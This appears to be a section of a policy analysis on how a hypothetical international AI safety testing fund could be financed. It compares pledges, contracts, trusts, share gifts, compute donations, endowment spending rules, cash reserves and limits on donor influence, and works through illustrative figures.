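If a company offers the AI fund $100 million a year for ten years, how much the fund can rely on that money depends on the legal form of the offer.

| Form | What the fund gets | If the company changes its mind | If the company goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Usually no legal claim | The fund gets nothing | The fund gets nothing |
| Contract | A claim to each payment | The fund can sue | The fund waits with other unsecured creditors |
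| Irrevocable trust | Assets that a trustee must use for the fund's purpose | The company can't take them back | Creditors usually can't reach them |
| Outright transfer of shares | The shares themselves | The fund keeps them | The shares may be worthless |

Many courts won't enforce a simple promise to make a gift. The fund would usually need a formal deed, or proof that it gave something in return or reasonably relied on the promise. A contract should specify the amounts, the dates and which country's law applies, and the payments should not depend on the fund's test results.

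A trust gives the fund better protection because the company hands over the assets at the start. A trust of $811 million earning 4 percent a year would cover all ten payments. A trust that held the company's own shares would be much weaker, because the trustee could follow every rule and still run out of money if their price crashed.

An outright transfer of shares lets the fund sell them and put the money elsewhere, but it can create a conflict of interest until the sale. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the company's nonvoting Class N shares generally become voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. If the AI fund accepted these shares, it would own voting shares in a company whose models it tests. The fund should sell them as soon as it legally can, through an outside manager who knows nothing about its test results.

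### Gifts of computing power

The UN would also accept gifts in kind, and its proposal includes a mechanism to pass them on. AI companies may find it easier to give computing time than cash, but the value assigned to that time depends on who calculates it.

When a company donates computing time, the AI fund should budget only the amount the gift saves it. Suppose a cloud company gives the fund 10 million chip-hours. At a list price of $4 an hour, the company can announce a $40 million gift. A large customer might have negotiated a price of $2, which would make the gift worth $20 million. If the chips would have stood idle and cost 50 cents an hour to run, the company has given up only $5 million. If the fund had planned to buy just 6 million hours at $2, it saves $12 million. If it budgets more than that $12 million, it will plan work that it can't afford.

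Computing credits are also hard to redirect, and they can't pay evaluators' salaries. They usually work only on the giver's cloud and may expire before a project is ready. A team that wrote its software for one type of chip may need months to adapt it to another. Credits for a company's AI models, like those OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply in Britain, are of little use to researchers who want to study a competitor's model.

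A contract could solve some of this by fixing the number of hours, the type of chip and the expiry date. It could also let the fund pass unused time to other research groups and require the company to pay cash if it fails to deliver.

### Living off an endowment

An endowment is a pool of investments whose owner spends only a small part each year, so that the pool can last indefinitely. To provide $1 billion a year, the hypothetical fund would need an endowment of $25 billion if it spent 4 percent annually, or about $33 billion if it spent a more cautious 3 percent. Velasco and colleagues describe the $400 million behind the foundation Current AI as an endowment. At 4 percent, it would provide $16 million a year.

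Curl's example of an institution that funds itself from its assets is the US Federal Reserve, which pays its costs from interest. But a central bank can create the money it uses to buy assets, while a safety fund would need a donor.

For now, the most likely donors hold AI shares. At $88.91 a share, a $25 billion endowment would require about 281 million Anthropic shares, a third of the Public Benefit Fund's planned stake. That is more than a quarter of the number sold in Anthropic's public offering, which Faisal calls the largest on record. The AI fund would have to sell the shares over months or years to avoid pushing down the price.

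Holding on to the shares would be risky. Faisal gives a closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading. By the next day's close, the 847 million shares had lost about $7 billion in value, as much as the hypothetical AI fund would spend in seven years.

If a $25 billion endowment held only AI shares and their price fell by half, it would shrink to $12.5 billion. The AI fund could then cut its spending to $500 million a year, which would pay for testing, monitoring and scientific assessment but no research. If it instead kept spending $1 billion a year and earned a 4 percent return from then on, the money would run out in less than 18 years. If AI shares had made up only a quarter of the endowment and the rest had kept its value, the same crash would have reduced annual spending to $875 million.

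A smoothing rule, such as spending 4 percent of the endowment's average value over the past three years, would give managers more time. If the endowment lost half its value and did not recover, spending would fall to $833 million in the first year, $667 million in the second and $500 million in the third, leaving aside returns and withdrawals. The fund could stop awarding new grants without breaking contracts for existing ones.

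Owning shares in AI developers would also give the fund a financial stake in its own test results. If it held $25 billion in one developer's shares and published a finding that cut their price by 10 percent, it would lose $2.5 billion, and the prospect of such a loss might lead even honest evaluators to look for reasons to delay publishing.

Another drawback of a permanent endowment is that it saves most of the money for later. The same $25 billion, spent over ten years while earning a 4 percent return, would pay for about $3.1 billion of work a year. If Gan is right that early research does more good, the fund should spend its research money sooner and endow only the work that must continue, namely testing, monitoring and assessment. That smaller endowment would take $12.5 billion.

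### How much cash to keep in reserve

A reserve only has to bridge the gap until a late payment arrives. If the other members pay on time, its size follows from three numbers:

*reserve = annual budget × largest payer's share × delay in years*

For the hypothetical fund, the result in millions of dollars is:

| Largest payer's share | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
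| 20% | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 30% | 75 | 150 | 300 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 | 400 |

The fund may need a larger reserve if other members also pay late. Suppose members owe $1 billion a year and the largest payer, which provides 40 percent, is a year late. The fund would be short $400 million, and if everyone else were three months late, it might need another $150 million, or $550 million in all. It could manage with less if it postponed new research. If it had signed contracts for only $800 million of the year's work and the other members paid their $600 million on time, a $200 million reserve would be enough to honour every contract.

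Velasco and colleagues advise holding 12 months of projected spending in reserve, which would be $1 billion. That is more than the fund needs to cover a single late payment. But if a payer that provides 40 percent of the budget left, the reserve would replace its contributions for two and a half years, long enough to negotiate a new contribution key or close some programmes in an orderly way.

They warn that this advice is untested for AI, and they found no published research that systematically shows which ways of financing AI succeed in poorer countries. They also write about AI development, where a year's delay may hold up a data centre. A safety fund has to keep testing models that companies are already selling, so it needs cash at least as much.

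If the fund set aside 5 percent of its income, it would take eight years to build a $400 million reserve. It could instead ask founding members for a one-off payment, which would be about $19 million each if split equally among the 21 countries that called for control of frontier AI. The fund should keep the reserve in short-term government debt or bank deposits rather than AI shares, which might crash just when it needs cash. Any money it had to keep for bondholders wouldn't count towards the reserve.

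Members may treat a large reserve as permission to pay late or as a reason to cut their contributions. The fund could reduce the risk of late payment by charging interest on late contributions and using those contributions to refill the reserve. Cuts are harder to prevent, because a finance minister can always argue that a fund with $1 billion in the bank needs less money.

### Limiting donors' influence

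Curl considers voluntary money more acceptable when it pays for extras, such as a one-off report. The AI fund could follow this advice by paying for the $500 million of testing, monitoring and assessment with compulsory contributions and for research with gifts. Testing would then continue even if an angry donor withdrew its money, though a research project could end.

Donors can still steer the work through conditions. Curl notes that governments sometimes forbid an organisation to spend their money in countries under their sanctions, which lets them bypass its normal decision-making. He recommends three rules from the law professor Kristina Daugirdas:

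- A project needs a minimum number of donors.
- No donor may provide more than a set share of a programme's budget.
- The organisation decides in advance which conditions it will accept.

Her example of an acceptable condition is that a donation must pay for vaccines. A requirement to buy coronavirus vaccines made in the donor's country might not be acceptable. The AI fund could likewise accept money for research on biological weapons risks but refuse it if the donor wanted to choose the models, require use of its own cloud or see the results before publication.

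A cap on each donor's share of a fund can force the fund to turn down money. Suppose no donor may provide more than 20 percent of the total, one donor offers $400 million, and the others give $600 million. The fund can accept only $150 million from the large donor, which is 20 percent of the resulting $750 million, and must turn down the other $250 million.

Velasco and colleagues put their 20 percent limit on votes instead, so the fund could take the full $400 million. They also recommend independent expert review of projects, conflict-of-interest rules, random forensic audits and protection for whistleblowers.

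Any cap should also count related donors together. Anthropic, its Public Benefit Fund, its founders and its employees could be listed as separate donors. They might disagree about what to support, but most of their money would come from Anthropic shares. If the fund counted them separately, it could satisfy a rule requiring five donors and still lose all five gifts to a single crash in Anthropic's share price.

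The fund could apply its cap less strictly to cash that a donor pays at once and without conditions, because the donor can't take it back. It could put the $250 million above the cap into its reserve, to cover costs when another payer is late. The donor might still hope for favours, and the managers might hope for another gift, so the fund should publish the amount and keep the donor out of decisions about tests.
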